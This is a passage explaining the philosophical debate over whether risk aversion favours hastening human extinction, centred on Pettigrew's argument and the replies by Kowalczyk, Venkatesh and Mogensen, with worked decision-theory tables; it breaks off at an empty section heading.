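# Kacper Kowalczyk on risk, non-identity and human extinction

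## The argument that aversion to risk favours human extinction

Kacper Kowalczyk is a moral philosopher who works on choice under risk and on population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will live and how many. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020), he argued that personal identity matters less in morality than most people suppose. While at University College London, with funding from Longview Philanthropy, he wrote *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) with Nikhil Venkatesh of the London School of Economics. In the article, published in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, they answer an argument that aversion to risk gives us reason to hasten human extinction.

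The argument grew out of a dispute about longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually reason that the future could hold so many good lives that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more, on average, than saving lives today. The argument for extinction keeps their account of what is valuable and changes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty.

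### Two ways to value a gamble

The orthodox rule is expected utility. Give each possible outcome x a number u(x) for how good it is (its utility), multiply that by the outcome's probability p(x), and add up:

EU = Σ p(x) · u(x)

Many people's choices do not fit this rule. Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953, and Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents it as a lottery with 100 tickets. People tend to prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities for the three sums make both choices best under the rule, because the first requires 0.11 · u($1m) to exceed 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second requires the reverse.

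Risk-weighted expected utility makes room for both choices. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended it in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, following earlier work by John Quiggin. The rule adds a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights and rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. In the form that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use:

REU = Σ [r(p(≥x)) − r(p(>x))] · u(x)

Here p(≥x) is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, and p(>x) is the probability of a better one. If r(p) = p, the bracket equals the probability of x and the rule reduces to expected utility. A convex function such as r(p) = p² gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability and better outcomes less, which is what risk aversion means here. With p², the step from a 99% chance to certainty has a weight of about 0.02, while the step from 10% to 11% has a weight of only about 0.002. Someone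 may therefore give up much more for the first step than for the second.

Suppose, for illustration only, that humanity's survival could turn out well, indifferently or badly, and that extinction has a utility of 0.

| If humanity survives | Utility | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | +100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neutral future | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Bad future | −100 | 0.3 | 0.51 |

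Survival has an expected utility of 50 − 30 = +20, which makes it better than extinction, but its risk-weighted value is 25 − 51 = −26, which makes it worse. Mogensen writes the rule in an equivalent form that makes the reversal easier to see. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. That gives −100 + 0.49 × 100 + 0.25 × 100, again −26. The person who prefers extinction here accepts the same values and probabilities as everyone else, and thinks a good future is more likely than a bad one.

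### Choosing for other people

On Buchak's account, an attitude to risk is a person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty, particularly how much to give up in the best case to improve the worst. More than one such judgement is rational, so it is unclear which to use when someone else will bear the consequences.

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposed the Risk Principle, which says that someone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise choose as though the person had the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She thinks that someone who chooses for another should do what nobody could fault. We can buy an acquaintance chocolate ice cream because most people like it, even though a sizeable minority would rather have vanilla, but we should not expose the acquaintance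 to some danger just because most people would accept it, when a sizeable minority would refuse.

"Reasonable" is narrower than "rational", since a very extreme attitude can be coherent but unreasonable. Buchak has indicated that it is not unreasonable, though close to the limit, to care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. Mogensen expresses this as r(0.5) = 1/6, which gives the better half a sixth of the weight and the worse half five sixths. The function p² in the illustration gives r(0.5) = 1/4, well inside the limit.

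In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) applied the rule to climate policy. She argued that decisions mainly affecting future people should be very risk-averse, because nobody knows those people's risk attitudes. Climate policy should therefore give more weight to the worse possible consequences, but still give some weight to the better ones. Buchak (2026) argued at a philosophy conference that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people, and that a single schema covers both known and unknown risk attitudes.

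In a 2019 lecture, reported by Pettigrew (2022) in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Buchak used her theory to argue that we must put money into averting extinction before improving the health of people alive now. She also argued that present health must come before improving the odds of a wonderful far future. A risk-averse rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so it favours preventing extinction if extinction is the worst outcome, but may favour extinction if something worse is possible.

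### Pettigrew's argument

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, considered an outcome worse than human extinction. He first circulated his argument in January 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. By August he had revised it as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022). *The Monist* published the article in 2024, in the same issue as the reply by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh.

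Kowalczyk assumes total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare and counts future people equally. In his model, welfare is human pleasure minus human pain, and one unit is a year of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure. The model has four possible futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live at that level for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁹ units. In the long miserable future, just as many people suffer for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The other two, extinction within a century and a broad middling category, fall between these. The last column of the table applies the risk function r(p) = p^1.5 to his probabilities.

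| Future | Utility | Probability if we do nothing | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities, the Happy Future Fund and the Quiet End Foundation, the second of which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to how likely they already were.

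The Fund has by far the highest expected utility. A donation to it adds about a billion units, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around 7,000 years of life. With r(p) = p^1.5, however, the Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second and the Fund last, because the miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one despite being a hundred times less probable. Most of this shift comes from the discount on the rare best outcome, whose weight falls to about a three-hundredth of its probability, while the weight of the rare worst outcome is only one and a half times its probability. On these figures, the gamble of survival has a value of roughly −10¹², well below that of certain extinction.

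Pettigrew's argument does not require much aversion to risk. A birdwatcher with the same risk function would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species, and otherwise none, as much as seeing about 35 for certain. Buchak's limit on reasonable risk aversion corresponds to a function of about p^2.6, which represents far more risk aversion than Pettigrew needs.

So far the conclusion applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a case about mountaineers. The leader of eight roped hikers must decide, with no chance to consult them, whether to climb a dangerous section where a fall would badly injure them all. The hikers agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are risk-averse enough to want to go down and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend, and infers that the more cautious members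 of a group deserve extra weight when a choice may harm them.

Kowalczyk modifies Buchak's rule because he thinks it is too strong. It would forbid a gamble on someone's behalf if there were a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. His version takes account of the evidence about people's attitudes to risk, applies only where harm is possible, and covers groups. He suggests that a group's attitudes could be combined by taking a weighted average of everyone's risk functions, with larger weights for the more risk-averse. Where different choices would lead to different populations, the chooser works out an average for each possible population and then combines those averages, again favouring caution.

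The full argument then runs as follows:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory selects when morality supplies the utilities, here total welfare.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The risk function should combine the attitudes of everyone whom the choice may affect, with extra weight for the more risk-averse.
4. Most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, so the combined function is risk-averse, and on the model's figures the Quiet End Foundation then scores highest.

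It follows that everyone, including people who enjoy a gamble, should give to the Foundation.

Pettigrew considered whether people in a long happy future might evolve a taste for risk, since scarcity and danger would no longer shape them. He replied that even then they would be the lucky ones, and that the risk-averse people who would suffer in a miserable future have a stronger claim to have their views considered.

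The ranking of the two charities depends more on some assumptions than on others. The January version took equal amounts of probability from each of the three futures in which humanity survives, which cut the chance of misery by a fifth and the chance of happiness by one part in 5,000. The August version drops this assumption, which was generous to the Foundation, and reaches the same ranking. The ranking also holds whether the initial risk of extinction is 1 in 100, 1 in 50 or 1 in 6. It is less robust if art, science and other achievements add value to the happy future beyond the pleasure they give. With p^1.5 the Foundation loses once they multiply that future's value by more than about 2.5, though with p^1.6 it still wins at a factor of eight. The ranking is also less robust if both charities spend part of their money on improving whichever future occurs. The Fund then soon overtakes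 the Foundation at p^1.5, but remains behind across a wide range at p². The model therefore supports firm advice for most cases of strong risk aversion, but not for mild risk aversion.

Pettigrew does not urge anyone to act on this argument. In January 2022 he wrote that he hoped it contained a mistake but had not found one. He thought the argument's existence cast doubt on the longtermist arguments it closely resembles. Mogensen takes the target to be a general way of setting priorities, which combines a theory of value with a decision theory and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In the more reserved August version, Pettigrew is agnostic about the overall lesson and hopes that readers will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions, without redirecting their donations.

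### Non-identity and the three disputed steps

Present choices affect which people will exist in the future, and so whose attitudes enter Pettigrew's average. Derek Parfit observed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that many policies are in effect population policies, because they change who will exist as well as how well off people will be. A couple who wait ten years to have a child will have a different child from the one they would have had now. Similarly, a policy that changes where people live and whom they meet will, over some generations, lead to a different population. If the people in that population have worse lives than the others would have had, but lives still worth living, they cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. The non-identity problem is that a choice can therefore be worse without being worse for any particular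 person.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh break the case for extinction into three steps and dispute each of them:

1. Since more than one attitude to risk is permissible, we should take account of the attitudes of everyone our action will affect, and give the more risk-averse ones more weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to do this unless we are acting as somebody's elected representative or legal proxy.
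2. Many future people may turn out to be risk-averse, so a choice that reaches a great many of them calls for marked caution on our part. They reply that a version of the non-identity problem threatens to make the rule unworkable, because our choices can change which attitudes future people have.
3. In such cases we should therefore support strong precautionary action, possibly including work to hasten extinction. They answer that even a very risk-averse person might do better to tackle directly the dangers that could make a long future miserable.

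## Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew's conclusion applies to people who like taking risks only because he asks them to defer to the attitudes of everyone their choice may affect. Deference is one of three views that the philosopher Johanna Thoma considers in her survey *Taking risks on behalf of another* (2023). The others are that we may use any rational attitude when we choose for others, and that we must use some particular attitude. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise two objections to deference.

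### Preferences about risk and people's interests

Their first objection is a dilemma. Suppose that a person's attitude to risk is only an idiosyncratic judgement about how to pursue goals under uncertainty, and has no bearing on what is good for that person. Then someone who wants to benefit them has little reason to follow it, except perhaps as their legal proxy or elected representative.

Suppose instead that preferences about risk do express what is in a person's best interest. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that plausible principles then conflict. They imagine choosing between two policies that affect only two people, Ann and Bob. In the table, a small benefit is worth 1 and a large benefit 10. The last column gives each person's risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p².

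| Policy and person | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First policy, Bob | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Second policy, Ann | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.981 |
| Second policy, Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0004 |

Ann's 0.981 is the sum of 0.99² × 1, for the chance of getting at least the small benefit, and 0.01² × 9, for the chance of getting nine units more. Bob compares 0.01² × 10 with 0.02² × 1. Both prefer the first policy, for the same reasons as in the Allais lottery. Ann can have the small benefit for certain and does not want to risk ending up with nothing. Bob will probably get nothing either way, so he prefers a chance at the larger prize.

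But the two policies differ only in who gets what. Under either policy, one person gets 10 and the other gets 1 in the first column, and one gets 1 and the other nothing in the second. In the third column the policies are identical. An impartial policymaker would therefore find their outcomes equally good however things turned out, and so, it seems, would find the policies equally good. If the policymaker made a third person worse off to secure the first policy, it is hard to see what could justify this to that person. Expected utility avoids the conflict, because by that measure Ann does better under the second policy by 0.08 and Bob does better under the first by the same amount.

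Four claims cannot all be true:

1. People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
2. Those preferences are risk-averse in a way that risk-weighted expected utility allows.
3. One policy is better than another if it is in the best interest of everyone affected. This is a form of ex ante Pareto.
4. Two policies are equally good if they have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits, whoever receives them. This is outcome impartiality.

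Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the claim that preferences about risk reflect people's best interest. It may still be rational for Ann and Bob to prefer the first policy, since a rational person can prefer something that is no better for them. But a policymaker who cares about their interests has one less reason to consult their attitudes to risk.

One could also give up outcome impartiality. In a note, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh discuss a weaker principle, prospect impartiality, which requires indifference only between policies that offer the same pattern of individual prospects. The first policy offers one person a certain benefit of 1 and the other a 1% chance of 10. Nobody has either of those prospects under the second policy, so prospect impartiality implies nothing about the choice and the conflict disappears. They reply that both principles are plausible and that accepting one does not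 rule out the other. This is fair, but someone who treats risk preferences as part of a person's good may still be willing to give up outcome impartiality to keep that view.

We may also have a reason, independent of someone's interests, to follow their attitude to risk. Mogensen compares ignoring that attitude to paternalism. If I act for your sake but follow my attitude to risk instead of yours, I put my judgement in place of yours on a matter that is yours to decide. This may be even harder to justify than ordinary paternalism, because I need not think my judgement is any better. The reason applies to anyone who acts for another person's sake, not only proxies and representatives. But it is based on respect for the person, and a total utilitarian may give that no weight.

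### Extra weight for caution

Counting everyone's attitude to risk does not require giving cautious attitudes more weight. Buchak concedes that her rule contains an apparently unprincipled asymmetry, since it gives more weight to the complaint that we took too much risk than to the complaint that we took too little. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention two rules that are more even-handed. One uses the average of all reasonable attitudes. The other ranks one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does.

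The case for the asymmetry therefore depends on intuitions about examples, chiefly the roped hikers. Pettigrew does not give the most cautious person a veto. In an earlier essay, *What we together risk* (2021), he rejected the principle that someone choosing for two people who differ only in their attitudes to risk must do what the more risk-averse one would do. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if a reasonable but cautious person might think the dangers outweigh the benefits, as long as the vast majority disagree.

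On Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's alternative explanation, the hikers' leader should turn back because she has a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent. They test this explanation on two other cases. If a patient agrees to a risky procedure that is beneficial in expectation, a doctor may perform it without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's approach seems to make this wrong, because the patient may well be risk-averse. It also seems permissible to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its equivalent in cash, though a risk-averse recipient would prefer the cash.

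Pettigrew can account for the raffle ticket, because he limits his rule to choices that may cause harm. In his own example, a holiday in Budapest is sure to be very good, while one in Bucharest may be good or absolutely wonderful. He thinks it is fine to choose Bucharest for a cautious companion, since the worst result is still a good holiday. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take this limit as a sign that the intuitions behind his rule were about harm all along. They claim only that a duty to avoid unconsented risks of harm would explain common intuitions more naturally than his rule does, not that there really is such a duty.

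The medical case is less damaging to Pettigrew than it looks. A patient's informed consent is some evidence that the patient is willing to take the risks, and Pettigrew's rule takes such evidence into account. A variation on the mountain case also favours him. Suppose the leader knows, from years of climbing together, that everyone on the rope would gladly go on, but she cannot ask them. If she needed their actual consent, she would have to turn back, which seems too strict. Presumed consent may be enough, but she can presume it only because she knows their attitudes to risk.

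Buchak has since tried to supply the missing justification, in a lecture on the asymmetry at the Australian National University (ANU) on 30 July 2026. In the abstract on ANU's *Jack Smart Lecture* page, she asks why we may withhold a chance of some benefit from another person, yet may not impose a risk of the same size without that person's consent. Her answer again links such choices to the distribution of benefits across people, and she argues that the principles for each support the other. Some philosophers doubt that the connection holds. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) argued that an earlier version of the argument relies on an untenable assumption, that people agreeing on a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

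Even if Buchak is right, her answer may not help Pettigrew, who addresses his argument to total utilitarians. If bad outcomes deserve extra weight because badly off people do, total utilitarians have no reason to accept the asymmetry, since they give a benefit the same weight whoever receives it.

### Choices that change people's attitudes

The second objection applies even if other people's attitudes matter. It concerns cases where our choice determines which attitudes there will be. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example "Earlier or Later?", you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. The earlier child is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up to value stability and avoid risk. The later child is certain to have a merely satisfied life, but will despise stability and like risk.

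Suppose a very happy life has a value of +100, a very unhappy one −100, and a satisfied one +10. The timid child has the risk function p², and the bold child has √p, which gives extra weight to better outcomes.

| Whose attitude we use | Child earlier (+100 or −100) | Child later (+10 for certain) |
|---|---|---|
| Timid child's, r(p) = p² | −50 | +10 |
| Bold child's, r(p) = √p | about +41 | +10 |

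Whether you have the child earlier or wait, you should have done the opposite. If you have the child earlier, only the timid child's attitude to risk counts, and it favours waiting. If you wait, only the bold child's counts, and it favours having the child earlier.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this puzzling for several reasons. The right choice depends on what you are going to choose, so the rule cannot guide someone who is still deciding. You also cannot avoid acting wrongly. And having a child who is certain to lead a satisfied life would be wrong simply because that child will like risk.

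Pettigrew's rule for uncertain populations combines the attitudes of the different people who may exist, but its advice can be unstable. On the figures above, waiting is better as long as the timid child's attitude has more than about a third of the total weight. Under the rule, the weights depend partly on how likely each population is, which here depends on what you choose. Once you are sure that you will wait, the timid child will never exist, so their attitude no longer gets that much weight and not waiting becomes better.

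A similar puzzle arises when preferences change. You might want to write the great American novel, but doing so would raise your literary standards so much that you would wish you had not written it. If you do not write it, you will keep your present standards and wish that you had. In 2006, Krister Bykvist proposed judging each life only by the desires you would have if you led it. On his view, you should write the novel if you would be more satisfied with it, by your new standards, than without it, by your old ones.

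Under Bykvist's rule, we judge each option by the attitudes to risk that would exist if we took it. This resolves "Earlier or Later?". The timid child's prospect is worth −50 by that child's own attitude and the bold child's is worth +10 by theirs, so on these figures you should wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that the rule fails in another case, "City or Suburb?". Wherever you live, your child is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. A child in the suburb will grow up timid and a child in the city centre will grow up bold, but the suburb is slightly more pleasant, which is worth 5 units in the table below.

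| Whose attitude we use | Suburb (+105 or −95) | City centre (+100 or −100) |
|---|---|---|
| Timid child's, r(p) = p² | −45 | −50 |
| Bold child's, r(p) = √p | about +46 | about +41 |

Each attitude, used consistently, favours the suburb by 5 units. Bykvist's rule instead compares the suburb as the timid child would judge it, at −45, with the city as the bold child would judge it, at +41, and selects the city. Under this rule, you would have to create a child who has the same chances as another possible child, but of slightly worse lives. You would also be assessing each option with a different risk function, although risk-weighted expected utility requires a person to use the same one for all their options.

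Pettigrew expected that combining the attitudes of different possible populations would be difficult. As a fallback, he proposed that if we would reject a risky option on behalf of each possible population taken alone, we should also reject it when we do not know which of them will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take him to mean that we should be risk-averse if every possible population will be risk-averse overall. They answer that this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the puzzles arise again if possible populations are risk-averse to different degrees. The second point holds under Bykvist's rule. If the city child were also risk-averse, but less so, with r(p) = p^1.5, the city would have a value of about −29 and still rank above the suburb, at −45.

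Their answer is less effective against the fallback as Pettigrew worded it, under which we check whether each population would lead us to the same verdict. Whichever child's attitude we apply to both options, the suburb comes out better, so the fallback would select the suburb. It is seriously doubtful whether all the populations that might exist over a billion years would agree about extinction. Pettigrew expects most people to remain risk-averse, but the fallback yields no verdict if even one possible population would take the gamble.

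Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention, but don't pursue, two other ways to avoid the puzzles. We could count only the attitudes that people have now, or only those that will exist whatever we do. Either way, we would use a single risk function for every option. If present people are mostly risk-averse, the Quiet End Foundation might also come out best on that function. But Pettigrew could then no longer claim to defer to everyone affected, because most of them would have no say.

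### People who may never exist

Mogensen has a separate objection, which would apply even if everyone who might ever live had the same attitude to risk. He uses a case like Ann and Bob's to ask whether we should combine outcomes or people first. We can work out the risk-weighted value of each person's prospect and then add up these values, which for Ann and Bob gives 1.001 for the first policy and 0.9814 for the second. Alternatively, we can add up welfare within each outcome and then apply a shared risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Under either policy, the total is 11 with a probability of 1% and 1 otherwise, so both policies score 1.001 even though Ann and Bob both prefer the first.

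Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes requires the method that starts from each person's prospect, because only the policy that both people prefer can be justified to each of them. But that method does not work for choices about the long-run future. If someone exists in only some of the possible outcomes, they have no level of welfare in the others, so their risk-weighted prospect is undefined, and so is the sum of everyone's prospects. In "Earlier or Later?", each child is certain to exist if you choose to have that child, so the problem does not arise there, but it does for nearly everyone who might live after the next few generations.

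One repair Mogensen considers is to count only people who are certain to exist, but this would make respect for people's attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to the distant future. Another is to give people a welfare of zero in outcomes where they do not exist. This would make the calculation possible, but he finds it incredible that people who do not exist have a level of welfare, just as it would be incredible for logic to have a temperature.

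The third repair works out each person's prospect assuming that a particular population exists, adds up the prospects within that population, and then applies the risk function again across the possible populations. Timothy Luke Williamson gave a counterexample with three equally likely outcomes, in which everyone has the risk function p². A dash means that the person does not exist.

| Gamble and person | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
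|---|---|---|---|
| G, Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| G, Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| G, Csaba | 0 | 0 | – |
| H, Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| H, Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| H, Csaba | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gamble H differs from G only in that Csaba exists in the third outcome, with a life worth living. But the repaired method gives G a value of 6.67 and H only 4.56. Under G each outcome has a different population, so nobody faces risk within a population, and the totals are 4, 10 and 10. Under H the second and third outcomes have the same population. Afryea and Beom-seok each then face an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 2.5 to each, and the total for that population drops to 5.25. The method discounts for risk within that population and then again across populations, so adding a worthwhile life lowers the gamble's value.

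None of this is a problem for Pettigrew if he can defend adding up welfare first, because each outcome has a total no matter who exists in it. He had already noted that any plausible theory based on total welfare will sometimes override a unanimous preference. In his example, a risk-neutral person and a slightly risk-averse person both prefer an option that is certain to produce one unit less in total than the alternative.

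In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to a draft of Mogensen's article, Pettigrew argues that we must primarily justify to people our choice of risk function, not the choice we make with it. He compares attitudes to risk with probabilities. Suppose Asa and Bea have the same evidence about whether the FTSE 100 share index will rise, but Asa thinks the chance is 50% and Bea thinks it is 25%, and both views are rational. We must choose for them between a guaranteed total of 2 units of welfare and a gamble that yields a total of 5 if the index rises and nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 2.5 on Asa's probabilities and 1.25 on Bea's. Utilitarianism specifies that total welfare is what matters, but not whose probabilities to use, so we may look for probabilities that we can justify to both of them without adding anything to our account of what is valuable. Pettigrew thinks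 we may choose a risk function in the same way. If Asa and Bea then object that we overrode a preference they shared, we can answer that they were each considering their own welfare while we were considering the total.

Mogensen replies that if no risk function is the uniquely correct means to good outcomes, a consequentialist should conclude that none is morally required. A duty to use the risk function of the people affected, he says, must come from an ideal of respect that is independent of good outcomes. He thinks such an ideal would also forbid us to override a preference that everyone shares between two options that produce the same total welfare. We could not defend overriding it by saying that we used their risk function, since every risk function would rank the two options equally.

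This reply is strongest when the totals are equal. Where following a shared preference would reduce total welfare, Pettigrew can at least say what the loss would be. But Mogensen's first point does not depend on the totals being equal, and it leaves total utilitarians without a reason to adopt other people's caution. He concludes that respect for attitudes to risk may lead only those who reject consequentialism to favour extinction. A total utilitarian who is personally risk-averse does not need a reason to adopt other people's caution, because Pettigrew's argument for them uses their own risk function.

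## What risk aversion and small chances imply about extinction

Pettigrew's argument applies directly to someone who is very risk-averse, even if they see no reason to defer to other people's attitudes. In their third objection, which is meant for this person, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant strong risk aversion but deny that it is a reason to hasten extinction.

### Four possible futures

They arrange the possible futures like this:

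| Humanity survives for now | Humanity soon dies out |
|---|---|
| Long happy future | |
| Middling future | Extinction |
| Long miserable future | |

The argument for extinction recommends moving probability from left to right. But we could also move it from bottom to top by working against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. Suppose two projects cut the chance of long misery by the same amount, but one makes extinction more likely and the other makes a middling or happy future more likely. The second project is then better on any attitude to risk.

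Mogensen's form of the rule shows why. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds weighted improvements. Both projects equally raise the probability of doing at least as well as extinction, but only one also raises the probability of doing better. Because r rises with probability, that project ranks higher at any level of risk aversion.

The two projects may not be equally good at preventing misery in practice, but on Pettigrew's figures, direct work would not have to achieve much. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation takes probability from the other futures in proportion to their likelihood, so it removes only about a hundred-thousandth of the already tiny chance of long misery. A charity that moved the same amount of probability from misery to the middling future would do better than the Foundation, because it would leave the chance of a happy future intact. Kowalczyk and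 Venkatesh also expect direct work to be more feasible, and more robustly good because it may benefit people alive now.

A defender of extinction could reply that extinction is permanent, while threats to a good future are hard to remove for good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that a peaceful end is not a realistic option. Even Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects to fail, because he would need everyone to comply and nobody to have a child by accident. Realistic attempts would be violent, and they would raise the chance of lasting misery by leaving survivors a worse and less cooperative world. For example, advanced AI might disempower humanity without wiping it out.

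Pettigrew's model does not include this kind of failure, and a small chance of it would change his ranking. If just one ten-millionth of the probability shifted by the Foundation went to long misery instead of extinction, the donation would not reduce the chance of misery at all.

This is an objection more to acting on the argument than to its theory of value. In a note, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were our options. A risk-averse total utilitarian may still have to accept that painless extinction would be good news.

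### "Doom Twice or Once?"

Even someone who favours extinction might see two reasons to delay it: humanity could learn more about how valuable its future would be, and it might become able to prevent unacceptable risks elsewhere in the universe. Risk-weighted expected utility can undermine both reasons. Decision theorists already knew that the rule sometimes favours refusing free information. Buchak defends such refusals, arguing that information can mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that the rule can also favour refusing a useful ability.

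Their example has two planets, ours and a nearby one. There is a 30% chance that all civilisations descend into dystopia and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0, and we add the values of the two planets. With r(p) = p², letting both civilisations continue scores −4 and ending both scores 0, so the gamble is not worth taking. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone. Or it can wait to see whether technology will let it reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there, which has a 50% chance, and then die out.

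| Fate of the other planet | Utility | Probability (weight) if we go now | Probability (weight) if we wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | +100 | 0.70 (0.49) | 0.35 (0.1225) |
| Extinct | 0 | – | 0.50 (0.60) |
| Dystopia | −100 | 0.30 (0.51) | 0.15 (0.2775) |
| Score | | −2 | −15.5 |

Waiting halves the probability of both utopia and dystopia. Utopia's weight falls to a quarter of what it was, but dystopia's falls only to a little over half, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. The new middle outcome takes a larger share of the best outcome's weight than of the worst's, so the score drops even though the middle outcome is better than the gamble it replaces.

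This is very odd, because waiting cannot turn out worse. If the technology fails, humanity faces the same gamble as before, which scores −2. If it works, humanity can secure 0. Yet the rule gives an even chance of these two situations a score of −15.5. Buchak's defence of avoiding information does not help here, since a new option cannot mislead anyone.

With risk functions of the form p^k, the result that going extinct now beats waiting holds for any k between about 1.94 and 3.3, which includes Buchak's limit of roughly 2.6. Below 1.94 the gamble on a planet becomes worth taking, and above 3.3 the rule favours waiting.

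Bernard Williams suggested that if we really took on all the suffering in the world, we would annihilate the planet, and other planets like it. A concern to avoid great suffering gives us a reason to survive, so that we can prevent it elsewhere, but a concern to avoid great risks can undermine that reason. A risk-averse defender of extinction may therefore have to disagree with Williams. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to abandon risk-weighted expected utility, and conclude only that the two concerns differ in important ways.

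### A rescue that will probably fail

Pettigrew's ranking of the charities depends on two very unlikely futures, the long happy one and the long miserable one. Ignoring such remote possibilities would block his argument, but it would also block much of the longtermist case for preventing extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has suggested that since humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives directly. This comparison holds if the future would contain about 10¹⁶ lives.

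Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, begins with this suggestion, which Bostrom does not necessarily endorse. Fanaticism is the view that any sure finite good is worse than any chance, however small, of a large enough finite good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), a leading defence of the view, discusses whether we should save one life for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Kowalczyk defends a narrower claim about rescues. However many people you could save for certain, a chance of saving some large enough number would be better, no matter how small the chance.

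He argues for it with a case that deliberately uses small numbers. A volcano threatens two islands, and you captain the only rescue boat, which can go to only one of them. You are sure to reach the small island, where there is one person. The large island has four people, but there is only a 1/3 chance that the sea around it is calm enough to cross.

Kowalczyk first considers an opaque version of the choice, in which you do not know who is on which island. For example, you might have lost the islands' address book but still have a list of all five inhabitants, A to E, each equally likely to be the one on the small island.

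| Chance of rescue | Boat goes to small island | Boat goes to large island |
|---|---|---|
| A, if you know A is on the small island | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, D or E, if you know they are on the large island | 0 | 1/3 |
| Anyone, in the opaque version | 1/5 = 3/15 | 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 |

In the opaque version everyone has a better chance of survival if you head for the large island. The rest of the argument carries this verdict over to the original case, with four premises about rescues in which death is equally bad, and life equally good, for everyone:

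1. If one option gives everyone affected a better chance of survival than another, it is the better option (the Greater-Chance Principle).
2. Saving some finite number of people is as good as saving the same number of other people (Impartiality).
3. Two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world (Statewise Indifference).
4. If one option is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third (Transitivity).

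In both versions, heading for the small island saves one person, while heading for the large island saves four if the sea is calm and nobody if it is stormy. Impartiality and Statewise Indifference therefore imply that each option is exactly as good in the original version as in the opaque one. The large island is better in the opaque version, so by Transitivity it is also better when you know that A is alone on the small island and will die if you head for the large one.

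The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chance of being saved in the opaque version is n/(n + m) if you go to the small island and pm/(n + m) if you go to the large one. The large island is better whenever pm is greater than n, that is, whenever going there would save more people on average. A large enough m satisfies this condition however small p is.

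### Caution and unease

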